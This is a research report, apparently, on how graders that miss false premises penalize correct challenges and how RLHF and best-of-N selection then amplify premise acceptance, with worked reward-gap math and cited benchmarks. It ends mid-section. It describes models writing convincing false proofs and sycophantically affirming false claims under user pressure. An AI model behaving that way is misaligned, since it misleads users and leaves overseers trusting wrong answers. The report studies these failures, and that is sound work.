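# When a supervisor cannot see that a request's premise is false: penalties for correct challenges and their effect on trained models

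## False premises, premise challenges and weak supervisors

Developers train language models partly on grades. A person or another language model reads a model's replies and marks some as better than others, and training then makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. This depends on the grader telling good replies from bad ones, which is hard when the request contains a false premise, a claim that it takes for granted but that is not true. The model can answer as though the claim were true, or it can object. If the grader has not noticed that the claim is false, it may penalize a correct objection because the objection looks like the worse reply.

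### Two requests

The request "Prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n" has a false premise. The formula, a variant of one that Leonhard Euler published, gives primes for every n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47, 53, 61, 71, 83, 97, 113 and 131. At n = 40, however, it gives 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41 × 41, or 1681. A supervisor who tries the first ten cases will not find the error, and neither will one who tries the first forty.

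A literal answer does what the request says and does not challenge the false premise. Here it might argue that whether a prime p divides n² + n + 41 depends only on the remainder when n is divided by p, so it is enough to check n from 0 to p − 1. For each prime p up to 37, n² + n + 41 is never a multiple of p in that range. The answer would then conclude that no prime below 41 ever divides n² + n + 41, and that the value is therefore always prime. Only the final inference is wrong, because a number with no prime factor below 41 can still be a product of primes of 41 or more, as 1681 = 41 × 41 is. A grader has to catch that one error in an otherwise correct argument.

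A premise challenge is a reply that says the premise is false. The shortest one here gives n = 40 and the factorization. A mixed reply gives the same counterexample, then proves the weaker, true claim that the value is prime for n = 0 to 39, because no prime below 41 ever divides it and it is below 41² for those n. The mixed reply still counts as a premise challenge, but it also gives the supervisor something like the proof they wanted.

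Models do sometimes respond literally to a request with a false premise. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how well automatic graders judge university-level proofs, includes a half-false theorem about minimum spanning trees (sets of links that connect a network with the lowest total weight). Several models invented graph properties to prove the theorem. On a false algebra statement, an expert grader found that OpenAI's o3-deep-research had done all the work needed to refute the statement but still asserted that it was correct. *BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark that asks models to prove false theorems, notes that models often write convincing but flawed proofs even of true theorems, and that only expert mathematicians, working by hand, can check the proofs.

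The second request is "Explain why the US Supreme Court overruled this decision", asked about a decision that the Court has never overruled. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested a similar request on four models from 2023, asking in what year the Court had overruled cases that it had never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the false premise 53% of the time, GPT-3.5 82%, PaLM 2 100% and Llama 2 only 3%. Llama 2's result is less impressive than it looks, because the model also did badly on questions whose premises were true. When asked about dissents that no judge had written, it often denied that the case or the judge existed, though both were real. A model that objects to nearly everything will make many unwarranted challenges, meaning challenges to premises that are true.

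The model's objection is easier to check for one request than for the other. A supervisor who missed the falsehood can confirm "Try n = 40" with one multiplication. "The Court never overruled this decision" claims that something is absent from two centuries of case law, so the supervisor must search later decisions or use a citator, an index of how later courts have treated a case. Without the index, the supervisor sees two confident assertions, and the literal answer, which is false, gives more detail: a year, the name of a later case and a reason.

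A supervisor can fail to spot a false premise, and can also fail to verify a model's challenge to it. A model can help with the first failure by including a short check in its reply. The wording of the reply probably can't fix the second, because the supervisor needs tools, time or expertise from elsewhere. Which failure applies depends on the supervisor as much as on the subject. A lawyer with a citator can settle the overruling request in minutes, while a challenge to a false claim in research mathematics may be a long proof that only specialists can follow.

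Some premises that look suspect are unsupported rather than false in the sense meant here. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported premises to school word problems. When the added premise was that Jones was born in Ohio and the question asked for a total in dollars, a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model calculated $42 without comment. Across four small models, objections were 8 to 30 percentage points less common when the model could calculate with the unsupported premise. The finding is also relevant to false premises, because they always give a model something to build a literal answer on. But a person who asks about Jones may be stipulating a price, and it is reasonable to go along with that, which is not true of a false premise such as "1681 is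 prime" because no one can make it true by stipulating it.

### How grades train a model

Training of this kind starts from a model that already writes fluent replies. The base policy is the model's distribution of replies before this training. For the prime request, it might produce a false proof on some attempts and the counterexample on others. The developer samples several replies, and a grader either picks the better reply in each pair or scores each reply separately. The grader may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades replies according to written instructions. Comparing replies can alert the grader to the problem, because the counterexample may appear next to the false proof. A grader who scores the proof alone doesn't get this hint.

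People cannot grade every reply in a long training run, so developers often fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second network that reads a reply and returns a single score. In the usual form, the probability that a grader prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores for the two replies. Suppose supervisors prefer the false proof to the counterexample in seven comparisons out of ten. The best-fitting difference in scores is then ln(7/3), which puts the false proof about 0.85 ahead. Developers can also skip the reward model and have an LLM judge score each reply directly during training.

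During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the reward model or the judge scores them, and an update makes replies that scored above the average for their request more likely and the others less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the base policy. The facts about 1681 affect training only through the scores, so if the scores are wrong in the same direction often enough, nothing else in the procedure can correct them.

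An answer key can take the place of a grader, but keys also contain mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions. In many cases, the model's solution was correct and the reference was wrong. The study warns that optimizing for scores on flawed benchmarks risks penalizing correct reasoning. This warning is an inference from the audit, and separate evidence is needed to show that bad grades change a model's behaviour.

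### Who can see the falsehood

A weak supervisor is a person or model whose grades are used to train another model that knows more about the subject being graded. Weakness depends on the subject, so the same supervisor may be strong on arithmetic and weak on case law. Whether a bad grade can stop a model from making a correction it would otherwise have made depends on what the supervisor and the model each know.

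| | The model knows that the premise is false | The model does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **The supervisor can see the falsehood** | A correct challenge can earn a good grade, and training can reinforce it. | The literal answer can earn a bad grade, and training can push the model towards checking. |
| **The supervisor cannot see it** | The literal answer may earn the better grade, and the model has a correction to lose. | The literal answer passes, but the model had no correction to withhold. |

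This report is about cases where the model knows that a premise is false and the supervisor does not. "Knows" means roughly that the model would give the right verdict if asked directly, for instance whether 1681 is prime. The line between knowing and not knowing is not sharp, since the o3-deep-research reply contained the refutation but still gave the wrong verdict.

A model may also miss a false premise because it doesn't know the premise is false. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used CREPE, a collection of real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. When the researchers asked models directly whether the premises were sound, even the best mostly said yes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave an average soundness score of 0.93 to the sound questions and 0.84 to the faulty ones. For many of these questions, the models may have had little knowledge to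 suppress, in which case a better-informed supervisor would be teaching them something new.

Most benchmarks of false premises belong in the top row of the table, because the people who build them know which claims are false. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such benchmark, BrokenArXiv, which is part of the mathematics testing platform MathArena. It takes statements from the abstracts of recent papers, alters them to make them false, and asks models to prove them. An LLM judge grades the replies almost perfectly, but its job is easy because it only has to decide whether the model is attempting a proof. A weak supervisor who grades the same replies in training does not know that the statement is false and has to judge the mathematics.

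### Ignorance and preference for agreement

A supervisor can also mark down a challenge they know is correct, perhaps because it seems pedantic or because they wanted a finished document and received an argument. This reflects an ordinary conversational norm. Linguists call it accommodation when hearers adjust what they take as given to fit what a speaker presupposes. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who mentions taking their dog to the vet. Hearers readily accept that the speaker has a dog, but they would less readily accept that the speaker has a penguin. Challenging a presupposition breaks the flow of the conversation, and Madiraju likewise notes that going along with an asker's premise is normally cooperative.

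An ignorant supervisor and one who prefers agreement may give a false proof the same high grade, the first because it looks like a proof and the second despite seeing the error in it. One way to tell them apart is to show the supervisor checkable evidence that the premise is false and ask for the grade again. If the grade reverses, the supervisor was ignorant, and the remedy is more information or help with checking, such as a calculator, a citator, an expert or more time. If the grade stays the same, more information won't help, and the developer has to change what the grade rewards, through the instructions, the scoring scheme or the choice of graders. Real supervisors are probably often a mixture, for instance someone who half suspects an error and would rather not look.

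Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with a user's belief that it would reject as wrong without the user's prompting. Either ignorant or informed supervisors could in principle train a model to do this, so sycophancy alone does not show that the supervisors were ignorant.

### How often models still miss false premises

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, May 2026) provides the best recent measurement across subjects of how often models fail to challenge false claims. The study put about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge to models, each in five wordings. In the most neutral wording, a user asks whether the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile (it lies west), and in the most insistent, the user demands a comprehensive report confirming that it lies east. Reasoning at length before answering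 helped only modestly, and models that did so still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five wordings.

The average hides a steep slope. The figures below are for each model with reasoning switched on, GPT-OSS 20B at its medium setting.

| Model | False claims rejected: neutral question | False claims rejected: demand for a report | True claims affirmed: neutral question | True claims affirmed: demand for a report |
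|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8% | 29.6% | 63.8% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.0% | 55.2% | 57.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9% | 52.9% | 66.9% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2% | 63.3% | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 60.7% | 74.3% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 58.8% | 80.3% | 91.4% |

The left and right columns together show that the models affirm more claims, both true and false, when told to write a report. This looks more like a shift towards agreement than a loss of knowledge. The researchers also read 240 replies in which two of the models had supported a false claim, and in 57% of them the reasoning had expressed uncertainty. The table's figures are averages over claims, so they do not show how many claims a model corrected in one wording but let pass in another. A measure of withheld corrections requires that count. An LLM judge labelled the replies and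 agreed well with human annotators on a sample. Another model wrote most of the requests. The tests date from December 2025 and January 2026, and stronger models have since appeared.

Models differ widely in how they respond to requests to prove something false. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof of a false statement 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. These scores are generous, since a model also passes if it only says that it cannot find a proof. Mathematical skill is not enough to explain them, since GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

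Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that models treat agreement as the outcome the user wants. That may well be right, but their experiment varies the wording of requests, not the models' training, so it cannot show whether the models learned this from graders.

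## How a supervisor that misses the false premise grades the replies

A supervisor who has missed a false premise can still grade carefully. The supervisor who tried only the first ten cases of n² + n + 41 believes the claim, so they expect a good reply to the request for a proof to be an argument that covers every n, and they check each reply for the parts of such an argument. They find nearly all of those parts in the false proof about remainders and none in the bare counterexample.

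The supervisor can find several faults with that second reply. If they are looking for the requested proof, they will probably call the reply unhelpful. If the challenge gives no reason ("I can't prove this, because the claim doesn't hold"), it reads like the excuses models make for tasks they can't do, and the supervisor may call it evasive. A supervisor who feels sure of the claim will call the challenge wrong. A reply judged unhelpful may keep some credit for accuracy or tone, but one judged wrong usually keeps none. The mixed reply, which adds a proof for n = 0 to 39, is hard to call evasive, though a supervisor who trusts the claim may still count its opening line as an error and its proof as incomplete.

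The same applies to the request about the overruled decision, because a correct challenge doesn't give the year, the later case or the reason that the supervisor expects.

### Human raters

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how people grade corrections, reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as "the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational", and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowd-workers then chose between a paragraph that argued for the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. Five workers judged each pair, giving 1,330 judgments, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

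The team ran the same comparisons on the preference model (or reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It also usually scored the explained correction higher, but at the hardest of eight difficulty levels it scored the false paragraph higher 45% of the time. Against a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", the false paragraph scored higher 95% of the time. When the team used the preference model to select the best of 4,096 replies from a model instructed to deceive, about 75% of the replies selected for the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. With an ideal grader, which selected a truthful reply whenever there was one, about 25% would have been sycophantic.

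The design favoured the false paragraphs, because the team selected each of them from 4,096 attempts and did not do the same for the corrections. The 95% figure also compares one short sentence with a polished paragraph, so it partly measures a preference for fuller replies. On the other hand, raters may well be harsher when a correction replaces requested work, such as a proof, than when the user asked for a comment, which leaves room for a correction.

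Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by difficulty, using the probability that Claude 2 gave to each being true, and for 76% of them that probability was below 1%. The model could therefore identify most of the claims as false, but the workers, who had no way to look anything up, sometimes preferred the false paragraph. The workers were not the users who held the beliefs, so ignorance explains their choices better than flattery does. The cause is harder to identify in ordinary preference data. In 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply a rater preferred. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%. Those raters may have shared the user's mistake, or recognized it and liked the agreement.

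The particular models behind these results are now outdated. The newer evidence is mostly about LLM judges, which do much of the grading that crowd-workers once did.

### LLM judges without a reference answer

An LLM judge that has only the request and the reply must work out what a correct reply would be. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges do this, using 1,200 model replies that people had labelled and a new set of finance questions. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study, judges performed poorly on questions they could not answer themselves, and agreed much better with people once they had a good human-written reference.

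A judge that cannot answer an ordinary question may notice that it is unsure. If it accepts a false premise, however, it can produce its own answer, find that the literal answer agrees, and grade with confidence. It has no reason to mark down a false proof that it would have written itself.

So far, though, studies have found that judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), endorsements of wrong answers made up at least 70% of judges' errors in 14 of the 20 conditions, and rejections of correct answers made up the rest. The two strong judges, a Gemini model and a Claude Opus model, wrongly rejected correct answers less than 5% of the time in every format that gave them a transcript from one of the participants. *QEDBENCH* cites a similar pattern in a 2025 study by Jain and colleagues, where judges accepted more than 96% of correct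 outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones.

This is some evidence against the worry that judges punish correct challenges, but I would not lean on it heavily.

The debate study did not test false premises, and an average over all correct replies can hide how a judge grades a rare kind. If challenges made up 2% of the correct replies and a judge rejected them all, its overall rate of wrongful rejection would rise by only two percentage points. A generous judge can also do harm without rejecting any challenges. If it gives a correct challenge 0.75 and a false proof 0.9, training will favour the false proof.

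### Answer keys

With an answer key, the grader doesn't have to solve the problem, but the grades then depend on the beliefs of whoever wrote the key. Suppose someone writes the question "In what year did the Court overrule this decision?" and copies a year from an unreliable source. The key then contains only that year, and the grader's job is to compare replies with it.

*TruthRL* (2025), a study of training models to be truthful, includes a judge prompt of this kind. Under this prompt, the judge must treat the key as always correct and give 0 to any reply that does not answer the question. The reply "The Court never overruled this decision" would get 0 because it neither matches the key nor answers the question. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly trained a model on factual questions, using a judge that compared each reply with a target answer. The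 reward was 1 for a reply judged correct and 0 for anything else, so a wrong year, a refusal to guess and a correct objection to the question would all get 0.

These rules make sense when the question is sound and the answer key is correct, because they stop a model from earning credit by dodging the question. It is also well understood that under these rules, guessing scores at least as well on average as saying "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Most widely used benchmarks score answers this way.

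The usual proposal is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −3 and "I don't know" 0, answering has a positive expected score only when p − 3(1 − p) > 0, that is, when the model's confidence p is above 75%. This helps when the model lacks the answer, but not when it has detected that the key is wrong, and there it may make things worse. A grader who counts the correct challenge as a wrong answer now gives it −3 instead of 0, while the literal answer that matches the key still scores 1. If the model can't guess which year is in the key, "I don't know" has the highest expected score, even though the model could correctly challenge the premise.

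### Rubrics that assume the premise

A rubric divides the grade into items, and each item can be written as if the premise were true. A rubric for the prime request might give 3 points for reducing the problem to remainders, 4 for ruling out every prime factor below 41, and 3 for concluding that the value is always prime. A grader who misses the bad inference would give the false proof all 10 points. The mixed reply would get 7, because it contains the same work but not the false conclusion, and the bare counterexample would get 0.

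*QEDBENCH*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides real examples. It has 272 university-level problems in ten fields of mathematics. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, which 48 experts with PhD-level training graded from 0 to 1. Seven LLM judges graded the same proofs with rubrics that the experts had refined. In the general template for the experts' rubrics, the lowest grade covers a proof that "may prove a different statement entirely". A refutation proves a different statement, so a grader who follows the wording closely could give it zero.

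In one case from the study's appendix, judges graded refutations of the half-false theorem about minimum spanning trees. DeepSeek-V3 agreed that a solution's counterexample was valid, but gave the solution 0.75 because it "fails to address the problem as stated, instead refuting it". Gemini 3.0 Pro gave a refutation 0.9 and explained that the prompt had probably expected a proof. Both judges detected that the theorem was false, so the deductions seem to reflect a preference for replies that do what the request says.

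According to DeepSeek-V3, the solution had correctly shown that one of the theorem's two properties was equivalent to having a unique minimum spanning tree. But an expert who graded GPT-5 Pro's reply, which made the same claim, called the claim "a wrong fact" and gave the reply 0.25. DeepSeek-V3's assessment was therefore harsh on the part of the solution that was right, though its overall grade may still have been too generous.

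In another case, the judges missed the problem altogether. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote a proof of an algebra statement that experts considered false. The experts gave the proof 0.0, and GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.9. The judges' comments describe the statement as an equivalence: the ring K[x,y]/(p) is an integral domain exactly when the polynomial p is irreducible. If that was the wording, the statement fails only for p = 0 and is a textbook fact for every other p, so the false premise is much milder than it first appears. GPT-5.2 Pro still missed a serious error in the proof, which wrongly claimed that K[x,y] is a principal ideal domain.

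Human experts did not always grade challenges more generously. On a different algebra problem, an expert gave GPT-5 Pro 0.0 with the comment "Solution states the claim is false". Three other models also got 0.0 on that problem, with the comment "Problem with the problem statement". If the statement was defective, GPT-5 Pro may have received a zero for pointing this out.

The researchers selected these cases as illustrations and do not report how often judges marked down a correct refutation. The judges explained their scores only afterward, in reply to a follow-up prompt, so an explanation may not describe what produced the score. In one instance, the same explanation, which gives reasons for a score of 0.75, appears under both a 0.75 and a 0.9.

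*QEDBENCH* reports rates for flawed proofs in general. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs that experts had failed, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0%. DeepSeek-V3 failed 12.3% of the proofs that experts had passed, the highest such rate. These figures include flawed proofs of true statements, so they are not rates for false premises, but they make it plausible that judges would often pass a proof of a false statement. Measuring how judges grade correct challenges would require requests with known false premises, correct challenges to each of them, and grades from judges that do not know which premises are false.

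### When marking down a challenge is reasonable

Models sometimes challenge true premises, and a supervisor who rewarded every challenge would train them to do so more often. Some scepticism towards challenges is therefore reasonable. The right amount depends on how often premises are false and how often the model objects to true ones.

Suppose 5% of requests have a false premise, and the model challenges 90% of false premises and 5% of true ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it correctly challenges 450 of the 500 false premises and wrongly challenges 475 of the 9,500 true ones, so about 49% of its challenges are right. If it challenges only 1% of true premises, the wrong challenges fall to 95, and about 83% of its challenges are right.

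A supervisor who scores by prior belief alone still thinks the premise has a 5% chance of being false after a well-informed model has objected to it. Suppose the supervisor grades each reply by the probability that it is right, and treats the literal answer as right whenever the premise is true. Given the objection, the challenge should get 0.49 and the literal answer 0.51 with the first set of rates, and 0.83 and 0.17 with the second. The supervisor who ignores this evidence gives 0.05 and 0.95 both times.

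The challenge is less convincing than this for two reasons. First, when a supervisor spots some false premises unaided, a smaller share of the rest are false. Second, in a pairwise comparison, the supervisor often sees the challenge next to a literal answer from the same model, so the model's replies give evidence both for and against the premise. The table gives the probability that the premise is false in each situation.

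| What the supervisor takes into account | Model challenges 5% of true premises | Model challenges 1% of true premises |
|---|---|---|
| Only that 5% of premises are false | 5% | 5% |
| The model challenged the premise | 49% | 83% |
| The model challenged it, and the supervisor would have caught half of all false premises unaided | 32% | 70% |
| Of two sampled replies, one challenges the premise and one does not | 9% | 32% |

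The last row relies on the two replies being independent draws, which is only roughly true of a real model. It still suggests that a supervisor comparing replies side by side can sometimes be reasonable in preferring the literal answer, even though seeing the challenge may prompt them to check the premise.

The supervisor's choice should also depend on how much harm each mistake does. If approving a false answer does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the supervisor should prefer the challenge whenever the premise has more than a 20% chance of being false. Most of the figures in the table are above 20%. In legal research, where a lawyer might cite the invented overruling in court, a ratio of four is probably too low.

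Real models can be much less reliable than the example assumes. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* tested a Llama model that was instructed to point out false assumptions instead of answering. It challenged 74% of the false premises, but it also challenged 57% of the sound questions, inventing objections such as "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". If about one in four questions had a false premise, as in that collection, only about 30% of such challenges would be right. If 5% did, the figure would be about 6%, and a supervisor would have good reason to distrust nearly all of them.

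All of this depends on the supervisor knowing how often the model's challenges are right, which they can learn only by having someone check a sample of them. LLM judges can't replace much of that checking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* studied methods that use a few trusted labels to correct biases in many judge scores. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, which is true of a weak supervisor by definition, no such method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

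### Challenges that the supervisor can check

A checkable counterexample, such as n = 40, lets the supervisor judge a challenge without relying on the model's track record. In the example, suppose that correct challenges always pass a check and unwarranted ones pass one time in a hundred. A challenge that passes is then right about 99% of the time, even if the model challenges 5% of true premises. But the supervisor has to do the check, and a rater who is working quickly or grading by a fixed rubric may not.

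An explanation doesn't always let a rater check whether a correction is true. In the comparisons by Sharma and colleagues, explained corrections did far better than bare ones, but the false paragraphs also gave reasons, and a rater who can't look anything up has to decide which reasons sound better. Some of the misconceptions they used can be checked by reasoning alone. For example, the product of two irrational numbers is not always irrational, because the square root of 2 is irrational and multiplying it by itself gives 2. The claim that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States can't be checked this way, so a rater without access to statistics can only weigh one assertion against another.

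A supervisor who checks a correct challenge can also mark it down if the model gives a bad reason for it. When the Llama model in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* explicitly challenged a false premise, only 53% of its challenges matched the reference corrections in an automatic comparison. In many of the other cases, the model may have been right that the question had a problem but wrong about what it was. A supervisor who looks up the stated reason and finds it false will probably conclude that the premise was fine.

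## How those grades become a reward for accepting the premise

A single bad grade has little effect on a model. Training shifts the model towards responses that get higher grades on average, so the damage depends on how often supervisors miss a particular kind of false premise and how hard the developer optimizes for their grades.

### The detection threshold

Let d be the probability that a supervisor detects a certain kind of false premise, such as the claim that a formula always gives primes because its first forty values are prime. In the simplest case, the supervisor gives 1 to a reply that fits their belief about the premise and 0 to one that doesn't. A premise challenge earns 1 only when the supervisor has detected the falsehood, so its average reward is d. The literal answer earns 1 the rest of the time, so its average reward is 1 − d.

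The reward gap is the average reward for literal answers minus the average reward for premise challenges on the same request. If supervisors detect the falsehood with probability d, the gap is (1 − d) − d, or 1 − 2d, so literal answers get a higher average reward whenever d is below one half. When supervisors detect the falsehood 20% of the time, literal answers have an advantage of 0.6.

A high overall detection rate can hide subjects in which supervisors miss most false premises. If supervisors detect 90% of false premises in arithmetic but only 20% in case law, and requests are split evenly, the overall detection rate is 55% and challenges earn slightly more on average than literal answers. In case law, however, literal answers still have an advantage of 0.6.

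Below the threshold, a majority vote widens the gap. If three supervisors each have an independent 20% chance of detecting the falsehood, the majority will miss it about 90% of the time, and the gap grows from 0.6 to 0.79. Real supervisors' errors are not independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, and that quality checks based on agreement between raters do not remove that bias. A misconception that most raters hold would pass those checks for the same reason.

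Partial credit for a challenge, like the 0.75 that DeepSeek-V3 gave a refutation, lowers the threshold. If a supervisor who misses the falsehood gives the challenge a credit of c, the gap becomes (1 − d)(1 − c) − d, and challenges earn more once d exceeds (1 − c)/(2 − c), which is 20% at c = 0.75. The threshold rises if a supervisor who sees the falsehood still gives credit for the literal answer. With c at 0, a credit of 0.5 for that answer means d has to exceed two thirds, and with a credit of 1, challenges can never earn more.

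The same threshold appears in an analysis of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method that reinforces replies scoring above the average for their request. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the checker makes mistakes, as when the tests for a program miss a bug. The outcome depends on J, the rate at which correct replies earn the reward minus the rate at which incorrect ones do. Correct replies eventually come to dominate if J is positive, with the checker's mistakes only slowing this down, but incorrect replies come to dominate if J is negative. For the simple supervisor, J is d − (1 − d), or 2d − 1, which is the reward gap with its sign reversed.

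Rad and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on validation problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. The experiment used artificial errors in grading code rather than missed premises, but the result supports the view that the sign of J determines the direction of training. It also means that a supervisor can be wrong quite often without doing this kind of harm. A supervisor who detects 60% of one kind of false premise still teaches the model to challenge it, though more slowly than a perfect supervisor would.

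### From a reward gap to changed behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much a reward gap changes a model's behaviour. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the paper counts accepting a flawed premise as a form of sycophancy. Its starting point is the standard objective, in which training raises the average reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The best possible policy under that objective is

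π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the request, y is a reply, π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base policy gives that reply, and r(x, y) is the reward for it. A larger β means more optimization pressure, because the penalty restrains the model less. The formula multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), which grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

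To follow one behaviour through this formula, let g be 1 for a literal answer and 0 for a challenge, so that the average of g is the share of replies that accept the premise. By Theorem 1, training changes that share by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

If every reply either accepts the premise by answering literally or challenges it, the covariance over the base policy's replies is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the share of those replies that accept the premise, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of literal answers and challenges. Acceptance therefore rises exactly when literal answers have the larger average weight.

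Theorem 2 covers weak optimization, where β is small. In that case e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in acceptance is close to β × p(1 − p) × the reward gap. Whether acceptance rises or falls then depends only on whether replies that accept the premise earn more reward on average than replies that challenge it.

Suppose every literal answer receives a reward of 0.8 and every challenge 0.2, the simple supervisor's averages when d = 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of accepting the premise by e^(0.6β), or about 3.32 at β = 2. A model that accepts the premise 40% of the time starts with odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Training raises these odds to 2.21, an acceptance rate of 69%.

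| Optimization pressure | Model that starts at 40% acceptance | Model that starts at 2% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 40% | 2% |
| β = 2 | 69% | 6% |
| β = 5 | 93% | 29% |
| β = 10 | over 99% | 89% |

A model that already challenges the premise consistently changes little at first. Under weak optimization, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the model that starts at 40% and about 0.02 for the model that starts at 2%, so the first model changes about twelve times as much. Shapira and colleagues write that a base policy that is confident regardless of the user's stance effectively eliminates the amplification. That seems right for weak optimization but too reassuring for strong optimization, since the model that starts at 2% still reaches 29% at β = 5.

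Rad and colleagues also analyse training without a penalty for leaving the base policy, where the protection only delays the change. The rate of change depends on the square of p(1 − p), so with d = 0.2 a model at 40% acceptance changes about 120 times as fast as one at 2%. But as long as J stays negative, any model that sometimes gives the literal answer will eventually give it almost always. A model that never gives the literal answer will stay that way, because the supervisor never gets the chance to reward it.

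Average rewards predict a trained model's behaviour less well as β grows, because the exponential weights favour the highest-scoring replies of each kind. Shapira and colleagues show this with an abstract example, and the request about primes can serve as a concrete one. Suppose 10% of challenges include a counterexample that supervisors check, such as n = 40, and earn 1, the other 90% earn 0.1, and every literal answer earns 0.8. Challenges then average only 0.19, and a model that initially accepts the premise 40% of the time accepts it about 71% of the time at β = 4. At higher β, acceptance falls, to 38% at β = 12 and 11% at β = 20, because the few challenges with a checked counterexample earn more than any literal answer. Acceptance can instead rise at high β if a few very convincing false proofs earn more than any challenge.

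Developers can also use a reward without further training by sampling N replies and keeping the one with the highest score. Theorem 3 gives the resulting change in acceptance as N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the base policy's replies that score no higher than a given reply. Raising N has much the same effect as raising β, because it concentrates selection on the top-scoring replies.

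In the example where every literal answer scores 0.8 and every challenge scores 0.2, this method returns a challenge only if all N samples are challenges. With N = 4, the model that starts at 40% acceptance would accept the premise 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). The model that starts at 2% would reach 8% with N = 4 and 48% with N = 32. One supervisor in five would have preferred the challenge, but that preference has no effect because the average score always ranks the literal answer higher.

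### From comparisons to a reward gap

So far the reward has been an average grade. When a reward model is instead fitted to comparisons, the comparisons that matter most are mixed pairs, each with one literal answer and one challenge.

For a mixed pair, let P be the probability that a supervisor prefers the literal answer. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic, B, as the average of F⁻¹(P) over such pairs. F⁻¹ converts a preference probability back into a difference in scores, and in the usual form it gives the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). Theorem 4 covers a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, trained on preferences that fit the assumed form exactly. The reward gap is then positive if and only if B is positive, and the proof shows that the gap equals B.

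The simple supervisor prefers the literal answer with probability 1 − d, so B is ln((1 − d)/d), which is again positive only when d is below one half. At d = 0.2 it is about 1.39, more than twice the 0.6 that came from average grades. The two rewards have different scales, and training depends on β multiplied by the gap, so β is a poor guide to the pressure on a model unless the reward's scale is also known. With the learned reward and β = 2, the model that starts at 40% acceptance reaches 91% instead of 69%, and the model that starts at 2% reaches 25% instead of 6%.

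How strongly supervisors prefer a reply matters, as well as which reply they usually choose. Suppose 80% of false proofs look sound and beat a challenge 65% of the time, while the other 20% contain an obvious slip and win only 5% of the time. Supervisors would choose the false proof in 53% of mixed pairs, but B would be about −0.09, so weak optimization would favour challenges. Counting how often literal answers win can therefore give the wrong sign when the result is close.

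Real preferences will not fit the assumed form exactly, so Theorem 5 allows for error. The reward gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P on mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. When B is 1.39 and δ is 0.1, the gap must be positive if the average error is below about 12 percentage points. When B is small, an imperfect fit can make the gap negative. In the paper's constructed example with four replies, B is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07.

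### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are, using factual questions from a test set by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they are "really not sure". In others the user doubts the model's previous answer and asks, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and public reward models scored all 128.

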